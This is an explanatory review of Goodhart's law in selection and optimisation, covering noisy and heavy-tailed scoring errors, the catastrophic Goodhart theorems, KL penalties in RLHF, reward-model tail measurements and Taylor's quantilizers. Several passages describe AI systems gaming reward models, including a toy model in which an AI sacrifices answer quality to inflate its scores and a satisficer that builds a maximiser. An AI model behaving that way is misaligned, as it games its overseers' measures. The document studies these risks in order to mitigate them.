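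Averaged over all the pairs of scores that options of unequal precision might produce, taking the top scorer still does better than tossing a coin. Its expected true value is 1.6, compared with 0 for the coin toss and 2.1 for choosing by corrected scores. Because the noise here is unrelated to quality, the top scorer is guaranteed to be at least as good as a blind draw on average, but this guarantee fails for some pairs of scores. When A scores 10, the uncorrected ranking is wrong if B scores between 2.3 and 10. A chooser who knows the noise levels can recognise these cases and take B.

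### Noise that depends on quality

Shrinkage requires the chooser to know how noisy each score is. Sometimes the noise depends on the option's true value, which the chooser can't see. The top-scoring option can then be worse than a random draw, even if the evaluator is unbiased.

Kwa and Thomas construct such a case in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. Their evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality, because errors in either direction are equally likely, but its errors grow very fast as candidates get worse. An extremely high score comes either from an excellent candidate or from a terrible one with an enormous error in its favor, and the terrible ones outweigh the excellent ones. Kwa and Thomas note that the construction works for any distribution of true values that has a finite mean and no lower limit.

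Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of candidates are average and worth 0, 10 per cent are good and worth 10, and 10 per cent are bad and worth −10. The evaluator scores the average and good candidates exactly, but scores the bad ones 30 points too high half of the time and 30 points too low the other half. The bad candidates therefore score 20 or −40. These scores average to −10, so the evaluator is unbiased, but every candidate with the highest score, 20, is bad.

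| Candidates sampled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value of the top scorer | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −8.5 |

Taking the top scorer works better than a blind draw with four candidates, about as well with ten, and much worse with twenty. The shrinkage formula can't fix this, because it adjusts every score by the same rule and leaves a score of 20 above a score of 10. The chooser needs a calibration curve from past records, and with one would take a candidate with a score of 10.

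Gaussian noise can have the same effect. Gui and colleagues study scores with Gaussian errors that average zero at every true value v but have a standard deviation σ(v) that depends on v. They assume that true values are bounded and that the noise is largest at a single value. They prove that as the score rises without limit, the expected true value tends to the value at which the noise is largest. If that value is below average, a chooser who samples enough candidates and takes the top scorer does worse than a random draw.

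This happens because the Gaussian log density of score s, for a candidate of value v, contains the term −(s − v)²/2σ(v)². When s is very large, almost all of this term is −s²/2σ(v)². A larger σ therefore makes the score more plausible by an amount that grows with s², while a larger v does so only in proportion to s. For large enough s, high noise explains the score better than high value does.

For example, suppose half of the candidates are worth 1 and their scores have a noise of 1, while the other half are worth −1 and their scores have a noise of 2. A blind draw is worth 0 on average.

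| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.89 |

A candidate with a score of 2 is probably good, but one with a score of 5 is almost certainly bad. Candidates that score above about 3.6 are worse than a blind draw, but only about one in 120 scores that high, so someone who compares five or ten at a time would seldom see one.

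Gui and colleagues also tested the theorem by simulation, with true values averaging 0 and ranging from about −1.73 to 1.73, and up to 512 candidates per choice. When the noise grew with quality, the expected true value of the top scorer was highest at 512 candidates in all six settings. When the noise shrank with quality, it rose and then clearly fell in four of six settings as candidates were added. The largest fall was 1.939. Since no candidate is worth more than about 1.73, a fall that large must end below 0, the expected value of a random draw. Rank accuracy, an overall measure of how well the score orders candidates, would have been a poor warning sign, since it was still as high as 0.828 in one of the failing settings.

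More accurate scores for the best candidates can also make selection less useful. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives an example in which true values follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Scores are exact except for candidates with true values between −1 and 1, whose errors are Gaussian with a variance of 4. If every candidate had errors of that size, the expected true value would keep growing with the score. With exact scores for the best candidates, it levels off at 1, not at 0 as the comment says, because the noisy candidates with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a very high score. The top scorer is therefore still better on average than a random draw, which has an expected value of 0.

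### Top performers

Careers offer an example outside AI. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, 2012) modelled a game of many rounds in which early luck could carry over into later results. The most skilled players mostly ended up in a second tier of good, reliable performers, while many of those at the very top had just been lucky early on. Denrell and Liu therefore advise people to learn from performers who are very good but not exceptional.

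A simple example reproduces the effect. Suppose half of all players are skilled and have an 80 per cent chance of winning a round, while the rest have a 50 per cent chance. Half of each group play ten independent rounds. The other half work in a field where early success brings later success, so the result of the first round repeats in all ten. Among players with nine wins, 96 per cent are skilled. Among those with ten wins, only 64 per cent are, because most of them come from the second field, where winning the first round guarantees a perfect record.

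A lottery is again a poor remedy, because a randomly drawn player is skilled only half the time. An employer who knows which field a record comes from can do much better by treating ten wins in the self-reinforcing field as a single observation. If the employer doesn't know the field, they should hire someone with nine wins.

### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the distributions come from. In the example of A and B, the choice can depend on the answer. B is better as long as the prior's standard deviation is below 11.8. If true values vary more than that, a score of 10 is believable even with a noise of 10, and A is better. A is also better if the prior mean is above 4.8 for both options, because A's score is so noisy that its estimate stays close to the prior mean, which is then almost as high as B's estimate. The same is true if A belongs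 to a class of options that are worth more than 4.0 on average while B's prior mean stays at 0.

So a chooser who is unsure whether the standard deviation is 4 or 10 can take B with confidence, but one who thinks it may be 20 can't. Commenters under Muehlhauser's essay have a similar disagreement. One compares an executive who trusts common sense with an analyst who trusts formal estimates, and points out that which of them does better depends on the assumptions. The analyst does better if all options look equally good beforehand, while the executive does better if true values vary widely and the formal estimate is always 0.

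The chooser can estimate part of the prior from the scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes a hierarchical version of Smith and Winkler's model, which treats the prior mean as uncertain and pulls each estimate towards a mixture of the initial guess at that mean and the average of all the estimates. If the chooser knows the noise variance σ², they can also roughly estimate the variance of the true values, τ², from the spread of the scores, because the variance of the scores is τ² + σ².

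Another of Muehlhauser's commenters offers a puzzle that can serve as a test. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a count written on it. One count is exact and reads 50. For each of the other nine, someone rolled two twenty-sided dice and added the difference between them, positive or negative, to the true number. These nine counts are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Their variance is 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5. That leaves a variance of only 5 for real differences between the boxes, so α is 0.07. The estimate for the box marked 60 therefore shrinks almost all the way to the group's average of 48.6. It ends up at 49.4, just below the exact box's 50.

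The exact box is the right choice, since the commenter had put 45 coins in every other box. A blind draw among the ten averages 45.5 coins, slightly more than the 45 in the box with the highest count. But the correction only narrowly picked the exact box. Nine boxes give only a rough estimate of the variance, and an estimate of 77 instead of 71.5 would have ranked the box marked 60 first.

Past choices provide a better check. If options with scores as noisy as A's have scored 10 points above average but turned out to be 2 points above average, then the right α is 0.2, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Records that cover only the options someone chose still work if the choices depended only on the scores, because selecting by score leaves the calibration curve unchanged. If hunches also influenced the choices, the records may be misleading.

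An article in *Pharmaceutical Executive* roughly estimates from industry data that the expected net present value of drug compounds chosen to enter Phase III, the large late-stage trials, is on average 25 to 45 per cent too high, and that forecasts of blockbuster profits are 100 per cent too high. A company could use these figures to scale down all its forecasts, but that would not help it choose better compounds. To do that, it would have to keep separate records for projects with strong evidence and projects with weak evidence.

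Gui and colleagues apply the same kind of check to the top of a ranking. They split a set of candidates with known true values in half. They use one half to look for a defect among the highest scores and decide how many candidates to sample, then test that decision on the other half. They also prove that no finite pool can rule out a downturn when choosing among more candidates than it contains. A record of choices among ten candidates is therefore weak evidence about taking the top scorer from a thousand.

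Options without precedent have no record of past outcomes. Muehlhauser's essay opens with such a case, in which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell receives an analysis that assigns astronomical expected value to work on existential risks from artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser concludes that some scepticism is justified, and the formula gives the same result for any estimate that is noisy compared with the spread of true values. How much depends on a prior that can't be checked against past outcomes, so two careful people may reasonably disagree about whether the option still ranks first.

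Ben-Haim prefers a rule that avoids the prior. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose score could be wrong by the most, in units of its own noise, before the option's value falls below that minimum. If the minimum is 4, A can tolerate an error of 0.6 units, or (10 − 4)/10, and B can tolerate 1.0, or (6 − 4)/2, so B wins. If the minimum is above 5, A wins. The choice therefore depends on the minimum, which someone also has to justify. A coin toss doesn't help under this rule either. At a minimum of 4 it can tolerate an error of 0.67 units, and at any minimum its tolerance lies between those of the two options, so one of them is always at least as good.

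## Heavy-tailed errors: the highest scores stop being informative

The highest scorer can be a poor choice even if every score is equally noisy and the noise is unrelated to quality. This happens when very large errors are uncommon but not extremely rare. A moderately high score is then good evidence of quality, but an extremely high one is mostly evidence of a large error.

### Two kinds of candidate

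Suppose half the candidates are good and worth 1, and half are bad and worth 0. A good candidate needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a bad one needs an error of 10. The odds that a candidate scoring 10 is good depend on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so a candidate who scores 10 is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors of scale 1, an error becomes 2.7 times rarer with each extra unit of size, so the candidate is good 73 per cent of the time. The Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom also has a single central peak, but the chance of exceeding a large value x falls only as 1/x³. An error of 10 is then 1.5 times rarer than an error of 9, and the candidate is good 60 per cent of the time. For a candidate who scores 100, the same ratio is 1.04, so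 the score is almost no help in judging whether the candidate is good.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value, Gaussian errors | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected true value, Laplace errors | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Expected true value, Student-t errors | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The Student-t density at x is proportional to (1 + x²/3)⁻², so the odds that a candidate with score s is good are

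((3 + s²) / (3 + (s − 1)²))².

These odds are highest at s = (1 + √13)/2, or about 2.3. At higher scores, the expected true value falls back towards 0.5, the expected value of a random draw. Extremely low scores are just as uninformative. A candidate who scores −1.3 is good only 24 per cent of the time, but one who scores −99 is good 49 per cent of the time.

Now suppose a chooser with Student-t errors has four candidates, who score 30, 5, 3 and 2.

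| Choice | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| Take the top scorer | 0.53 |
| Draw from all four | 0.68 |
| Draw from the three lower scorers | 0.73 |
| Take the candidate who scored 2 | 0.75 |

Both draws do better than choosing the top scorer, and choosing the candidate closest to the peak of the curve does better still. With Gaussian errors, the candidate who scored 30 would be the best choice, and either draw would do worse.

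Only about one candidate in 800 scores above 10, so taking the top scorer works well in small pools. Gui and colleagues calculate that with these errors it works best with 11 candidates.

| Candidates sampled | 1 | 11 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value of the top scorer | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Because the errors are independent of true value, the top scorer is on average never worse than a random draw. But sampling 100,000 candidates takes a lot of work and brings almost no benefit.

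### When true value has no upper limit

If some candidates are extremely good, a very high score could come from one of them or from a large error. Which is more likely depends on whether true value or error has the heavier tail.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains this by how quickly large values become rare. Fewer than 1 per cent of Gaussian values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. A high total is therefore much more likely to come from two moderately large components than from one huge one, so a high score usually reflects some true value and some error. With the earlier Student-t distribution, 55 per cent of values above 4 are also above 5, so a high total usually comes from one huge component and one ordinary one.

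If true value and error both follow this Student-t distribution, a candidate who scores 100 has an expected true value of 50, half the score, just as if both were Gaussian with equal variance. But the candidate's true value is almost certainly about 100 or about 0, with even odds, so a forecast of 50 is right on average but nearly always off by about 50.

If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the huge component is almost always the error. In *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, Kwa and Thomas prove a theorem about this for independent V and X. It has three further conditions:

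- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows, where X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors.
- For some p > 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as the threshold t grows. Candidates that score above a very high threshold are then worth no more, on average, than candidates drawn at random. Kwa and Thomas call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it is only as bad as not selecting at all.

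The second condition means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The limit is 2 because either error can be the large one. With the Student-t distribution above, one error above 100 is about 14,000 times as likely as two above 50. With standard Gaussian errors, two above 5 are about ten billion times as likely as one above 10. Power-law and log-normal errors are subexponential, as are errors with tails that fall like e^(−xᵃ) with 0 < a < 1.

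The third condition requires the error's tail to be heavier than the true value's by more than a factor of t, because the rare candidates whose true value alone reaches the threshold t are each worth at least t. Suppose errors and true values both follow Student-t distributions, with 3 degrees of freedom for the errors. If true values have 5 degrees of freedom, the theorem applies, and the expected true value returns to the mean of 0 as the threshold rises. With 4, true value still has the lighter tail, but its expected value settles at about 3.6. With 3.5, it grows without limit.

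When true value and error both have power-law tails, the correlation between score and true value among top candidates turns negative only if the error's tail is heavier and the two exponents differ by more than one. This is the same boundary as in Kwa and Thomas's theorem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that a heavier error tail is enough, but the constant in their formula has the sign they give it only under this stricter condition.

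To prove the theorem, Kwa and Thomas divide candidates into four groups by true value. The dividing lines use a function h(t) that grows without limit but very slowly.

- **V below −h(t).** These candidates are rare and need even larger errors than the others, so they hardly affect the average.
- **V between −h(t) and h(t).** Almost all candidates are in this group. The error's tail is so flat that P(X > t − v) is nearly the same for every true value v in the range. The threshold therefore selects among them almost blindly, and their average stays close to E[V].
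- **V between h(t) and t − h(t).** These candidates need a large true value and a large error at once, which is too unlikely to matter when X is subexponential.
- **V above t − h(t).** These candidates nearly reach the threshold on true value alone. Their effect on the average is roughly t · P(V > t) / P(X > t), which the third condition sends to zero.

Kwa and Thomas also prove a converse for light-tailed errors. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0, as it does for Gaussian errors, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then E[V | U > t] grows without limit. For any level c, a candidate worth less than c needs an error above t − c to be selected, while an error above t − c − 1 is enough for one worth more than c + 1. As t grows, the probability of the larger error becomes negligible relative to that of the smaller one, so the share of selected candidates worth less than c vanishes.

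### Three outcomes when true value is bounded

Laplace errors satisfy neither theorem, because each extra unit makes them rarer by the same factor. Gui and colleagues cover all three kinds of error for true values that lie within fixed limits and are independent of the error. Their classification depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error density falls at very large errors. If λ is the limit of that slope, the expected true value at extreme scores tends to

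E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

| Slope at very large errors | Examples | Limit of expected true value | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows without limit | Gaussian | The highest possible true value | 1 |
| Settles at a positive λ | Laplace, logistic | A plateau between the mean and the maximum | 0.73 |
| Tends to zero | Student-t, Pareto, log-normal | The mean of all candidates | 0.5 |

A candidate worth one unit more needs one unit less error to reach the same score. The slope, meaning how steeply the log density of the errors falls, measures how much more likely this makes the score. For Gaussian errors this advantage keeps growing with the score, so a high enough score could plausibly come only from the best candidates. For Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, the slope at an error of x is 4x/(3 + x²), or about 4/x for large x, so the advantage shrinks toward zero as the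 score rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the same results in a different way, assuming true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors of mean 1/λ, the expected true value levels off at e^λ/(e^λ − 1) − 1/λ, which is 0.58 for a mean of 1 and 0.90 for a mean of 0.1. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to the average of all candidates.

They also simulated log-normal errors and saw the expected true value rise, fall, and rise again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the expected true value must eventually return to the mean, because this case meets all the conditions of Kwa and Thomas's theorem.

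A higher correlation between score and true value postpones the decline but doesn't prevent it. Gui and colleagues simulated choices among up to 512 candidates, with correlations from 0.5 to 0.95. With Student-t errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, the top scorer's expected true value rose and then fell at every correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, though in theory it must eventually fall. For large pools of n candidates, the top scorer's advantage over a blind draw shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512, this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30.

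The best number of candidates depends mainly on the shape of the errors and much less on their size. In the example with good and bad candidates, the best number is 5 when the errors have one degree of freedom, 11 when they have three, and 22 to 24 when they have five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes these numbers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a much more cautious rule. They say that selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and true value, can be counterproductive. Under this rule, a chooser should keep at least about the top half when the correlation is 0.9, and selecting only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is bad general advice because it would forbid any selection in the Student-t example, where the correlation is only 0.28 but taking the best of 11 raises the expected true value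 from 0.50 to 0.73.

A few heavy-tailed errors are enough to make the highest scores uninformative. Suppose errors are Gaussian except that one score in a thousand has a Student-t error instead, perhaps because someone misread a form. A candidate who scores 4 is good 97 per cent of the time. This drops to 72 per cent at a score of 6 and 60 per cent at 10, the same as if every error were Student-t. Only about one candidate in 160,000 scores above 6, so someone choosing among a hundred will almost never encounter the problem.

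Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of known bad candidates who score above each level. If the line keeps getting steeper, errors are light-tailed and higher scores remain informative. If the line is straight, the information gained from higher scores plateaus. If it flattens out, the very highest scores may be misleading. This test works only if enough bad candidates have high scores to show the tail and good candidates have the same kind of errors.

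### Staying close to the base distribution

A cautious chooser might allow selection to change the base distribution only slightly. Developers of language models do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The training typically maximises

E[U] − β · KL(new model ‖ base model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers P is from the base distribution P₀. It is the average of log(P/P₀) over answers from the new model. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the base model.

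Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty gives no protection if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any positive KL limit, some model has an average score above the target and stays within the limit.

They construct such a model by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the base model's scores follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, so a score above 10,000 occurs about once in 900 billion answers. A new model produces such a score once in every thousand answers and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average score is 15 points higher, but its KL divergence from the base model is 0.02, compared with 0.19 for taking the higher-scoring of two random answers.

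If the new model instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, the average again rises by 15 points, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. With Gaussian scores of standard deviation 1, raising the average by 15 points requires a divergence of at least 112.5.

If true value is light-tailed, a penalty that keeps the KL divergence from the base model close to zero also prevents much improvement in average true value. The score can still grow without limit. This result doesn't require errors to be independent of true value.

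The penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The best model under the penalty multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If the average of e^(X/β) is finite, the error factor cancels out of the distribution of true values because the errors are independent of V. The average true value is therefore the same as if the developer had seen V directly. Kwa and colleagues prove that this average grows without limit as β shrinks, provided V has no upper limit.

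Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both score and KL divergence than to find one of the bad models with a tiny divergence. Such models score highly under the penalised objective, but it has other good solutions. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, an AI can change the quality of its answers, how often it inflates their scores, and by how much. Once scores are very high, it gains more by giving up quality to inflate them further than by inflating them less often.

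Limiting the reward itself prevents the problem but can create another. A trading program should be rewarded for profit, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. If its developers limit the reward, they penalize the program no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly Gaussian, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama text. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens did too.

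Random samples rarely include the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1 per cent of answers would have produced a divergence of 13.35 while raising the average score by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, since large positive errors could be offset by very low true values.

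These measurements don't explain why earlier experiments found that optimizing too hard against small reward models lowers true quality, since independent, light-tailed errors can't cause that. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on true value, though they note that OpenAI's reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

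### Errors that depend on the candidate

Vanessa Kosoy, the reviewer who used the example of smiling faces, also objects to how *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies the theorem to AI safety proposals rated by a human expert. A proposal may contain "superhumanly clever manipulation and psychological warfare". The error in its rating then comes from its content, and Kosoy doesn't expect such errors to behave like independent noise. Kosoy adds that the essay never says what the base distribution over proposals represents.

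Kwa and Thomas don't expect independence to hold either, and note that some excellent plans may be easier to evaluate than others, since a computer can check a formal proof. They also admit that training a model differs from selecting among random samples, and that splitting a score into true value plus error may be unnatural. They advise anyone who relies on ratings of AI-generated safety plans to have evidence that the errors are light-tailed, a reason why training will behave differently from selection, or an argument that the dependence helps.

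Dependence between candidates' errors and their true worth can help or hurt greatly, even if the scores look much the same. In the earlier example, bad candidates are worth 0 and good ones are worth 1. If the bad candidates have Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom and the good ones have Gaussian errors, a candidate who scores 2 is good 78 per cent of the time, but one who scores 5 is good only 3 per cent of the time. If the error distributions are swapped, the figures are 79 per cent and more than 99.9 per cent. The upper tail of the scores is equally heavy in both cases, so the chooser can't judge from tail shape alone whether to trust a score of 5.

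Gui and colleagues give a formula for candidates that are either good or bad, without assuming independence. The odds that a candidate with score s is good equal the overall odds multiplied by p₁(s)/p₀(s), where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of that score among good and bad candidates. This answers much of Kosoy's objection for choosers who have enough labelled candidates with high scores, because they can estimate the ratio directly. It doesn't help with kinds of manipulation that are absent from the labelled candidates.

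Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a harmful form of dependence in which worse candidates tend to have larger errors. True value follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the errors have power-law tails. As the selection threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls towards 0, so strict selection is much worse than a blind draw. The value falls faster when the tails are lighter. At a threshold of 30, the selected candidates are worth about 0.001 on average if the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and about 0.00004 if it is 1/x³. In this model, only very bad candidates can have an error of 30, and when such errors are rarer, the candidates with them must be worse.

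If true value has no lower limit, the result can be worse still. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but have slightly heavier tails for worse candidates. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls without limit. Their example solves the exercise, left open by Kwa and Thomas, of finding an unbiased evaluator with bounded error variance that still leads to unlimited harm.

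Later work sometimes leaves out the role of dependence. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites El-Mhamdi and Hoang for the claim that over-optimisation can drive expected true value to minus infinity. It presents this as an extreme case of heavy-tailed error and doesn't mention that the proof requires the errors to depend on true value. When the errors are independent of true value, even the heaviest tails can only bring expected true value back down to the average.

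Maier and colleagues use these results to argue for limiting how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI systems, because nobody can know in advance where the harm begins. They also argue that optimisation sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out. Their case for severe harm relies much more on this claim, which is about dependence, than on the tail theorems.

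## Drawing at random from the top fraction: Taylor's quantilizer

A chooser who distrusts the highest scores but wants something better than a blind draw can pick at random from the top fraction of candidates. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), analysed this rule in *Quantilizers* (2016) and called any agent that follows it a quantilizer. Taylor designed it for powerful AI systems whose goals leave out things their operators care about. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

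### How the rule works

The chooser starts with a base distribution over candidates and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The base distribution might cover the actions a person could take in the same situation, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the candidates by proxy score, takes them from the top until their combined base probability reaches q, and draws one of them at random in proportion to base probability.

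Suppose Ada scores highest, Ben second and Cal last, and a firm that hires by habit would take Ada 10 per cent of the time, Ben 40 per cent and Cal 50 per cent. With q = 0.25, the top quarter of that probability consists of Ada's 10 percentage points and 15 of Ben's 40. The quantilizer therefore hires Ada 40 per cent of the time, Ben 60 per cent and Cal never. At q = 1 it hires each candidate as often as the firm would by habit, and at q = 0.1 or below it always hires Ada.

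The rule resembles satisficing, which means accepting any candidate whose score is high enough. But an AI system that satisfices could reach its threshold by building a second system that maximises the score. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability.

### The limit on hidden costs

Write γ(a) for the base probability of candidate a and P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Candidates inside the top fraction have P(a) = γ(a)/q. A candidate on the boundary has less than that, and everyone below has zero. So for every candidate

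P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy score ignores, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all candidates gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. At q = 0.1 the factor is ten, and at q = 0.01 it is a hundred. The bound holds even if the chooser doesn't know which candidates carry the cost.

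No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. Suppose a rule guarantees at most 1/q times the base cost, whatever the costs turn out to be. It cannot give any candidate a a probability above γ(a)/q, because a cost that fell on that candidate alone would then violate the guarantee. Within these limits, the rule maximises expected score by giving the top candidates as much probability as allowed, which is what the quantilizer does. A commenter under the essay *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, more so than the general idea of staying close to safe behaviour.

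Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses the limit to derive a guarantee about true value. If no candidate's true value exceeds its score, and scores exceed true values by at most k on average under the base distribution, then the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. With a suitable q, no rule can guarantee a higher expected true value.

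The guarantee depends heavily on the condition that candidates are never better than their scores. If they can be better by up to b, the guarantee drops by a further b(1 − q)/q, which is 99 for b = 1 and q = 0.01. The drop is this large because hidden benefits among the lower-ranked 99 per cent could offset very large hidden harms in the top hundredth, keeping the average for the base distribution acceptable. If hidden benefits have no limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and only copying the base distribution is safe. MIRI also concedes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

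Carey also considers the opposite case, where hidden benefits are unlimited but each hidden loss is capped. Spreading the risk then doesn't help, because the top scorer's loss is under the same cap and its score is higher. Depending on the numbers, the best guarantee comes from either the top scorer or the base distribution, never from a quantilizer in between.

### A disaster with odds of one in a million

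Suppose we add a disaster to the equal Gaussian setting, where true value and error each have a standard deviation of 1. The disaster lowers true value by 1,000, has a base probability of one in a million, and scores higher than everything else. It reduces the average value of a blind draw by only 0.001, but a maximiser that searches the whole distribution picks it every time.

| Fraction q | Expected true value before the disaster | Expected cost of the disaster | Net expected true value |
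|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.23 |
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 0.1 | 1.78 |
| 0.0045 | 2.07 | 0.22 | 1.85 |
| 0.001 | 2.38 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 0.0001 | 2.80 | 10 | −7.20 |

Narrowing the fraction from a tenth to a hundredth raises the ordinary true value by 0.64 and the expected loss from disaster by only 0.09. Narrowing it again to a ten-thousandth raises them by another 0.91 and 9.9. The best fraction, q, is about 0.0045, where a candidate right at the cutoff is worth exactly as much as the average draw from above it, counting the expected loss from disaster. A larger q would add candidates worth less than this average, and a smaller q would remove candidates worth more.

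Best-of-100 can also make a candidate at most 100 times likelier than a single random draw would, because it draws only 100 times. Its net expected true value is 1.67, compared with 1.78 for the quantilizer with the same limit. Best-of-100 sometimes keeps a candidate from outside the top 1%, which lowers its average without making the disaster appreciably less likely.

### Can randomness help?

The table is consistent with the rule that a draw cannot beat the best single candidate, because a chooser who knows that the top-scoring millionth is a disaster can take a candidate just below it, worth about 3.4. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more generally in the essay *Worse Than Random* (2008) that randomness improves a method only if some step was doing worse than random, and that whoever notices this can usually use the same knowledge to design a better method without randomness.

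Yudkowsky's example is a lock with 160,000 combinations. Someone who tries 0-0-0-0 over and over will probably never open it. Random tries succeed after 160,000 attempts on average, but working through the combinations in order takes only about 80,000. Yudkowsky makes exceptions for clever opponents and for cases where using all one's knowledge would take too much computation.

The sequel, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, examines a case where a proof seems to show that randomness helps. A program combines the yes-or-no predictions of n experts and halves an expert's weight after each mistake. If the best expert makes m mistakes, a program that always follows the weighted majority makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. If it instead answers at random in proportion to the weights, it makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes on average. For 16 experts, the best of whom makes ten mistakes,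 the limits are about 34 and 19.

Yudkowsky replies that the limit is lower because the opponent is restricted. Both proofs cover the worst possible sequence of questions, but the second assumes that whoever sets the questions can't see the program's random numbers. An opponent with a copy of those numbers could defeat the randomised program as well. Yudkowsky therefore predicts that following the majority works better on ordinary data, which nobody has chosen to defeat the program. The physicist E. T. Jaynes similarly wrote that for any randomised method there is a nonrandomised one that "delivers better performance but requires more thought".

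In *The Power of Noise*, Steinhardt largely sides with Scott Aaronson against Yudkowsky, but the two sides are answering different questions. A small change to the disaster example shows the difference. Suppose there are exactly a million equally likely candidates and one is the disaster.

- If the chooser thinks the disaster could be any candidate with equal probability, taking the top scorer risks only 0.001 and brings an expected true value of about 3.4. A draw from the top hundredth brings only 1.88.
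- If the chooser is sure that the disaster scores highest, the runner-up is the best choice, at about 3.3.
- If the chooser has no idea where the disaster is and wants a guarantee that holds wherever it is, any fixed choice might lose 1,000. A draw from the top hundredth picks any given candidate at most once in 10,000 times, so it guarantees about 1.78.

Yudkowsky's argument shows which choice is best on average for someone with definite beliefs, while Taylor's theorem shows which rule limits the damage when someone can't say which candidates are dangerous. The random numbers do stay hidden in most applications, because a flaw in a proxy usually exists before the draw and doesn't change in response to it. But Taylor's guarantee still depends on the belief that disasters are rare in the base distribution. Using a quantilizer therefore requires an estimate of the average harm across that distribution,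 rather than beliefs about the hidden harm of every candidate.

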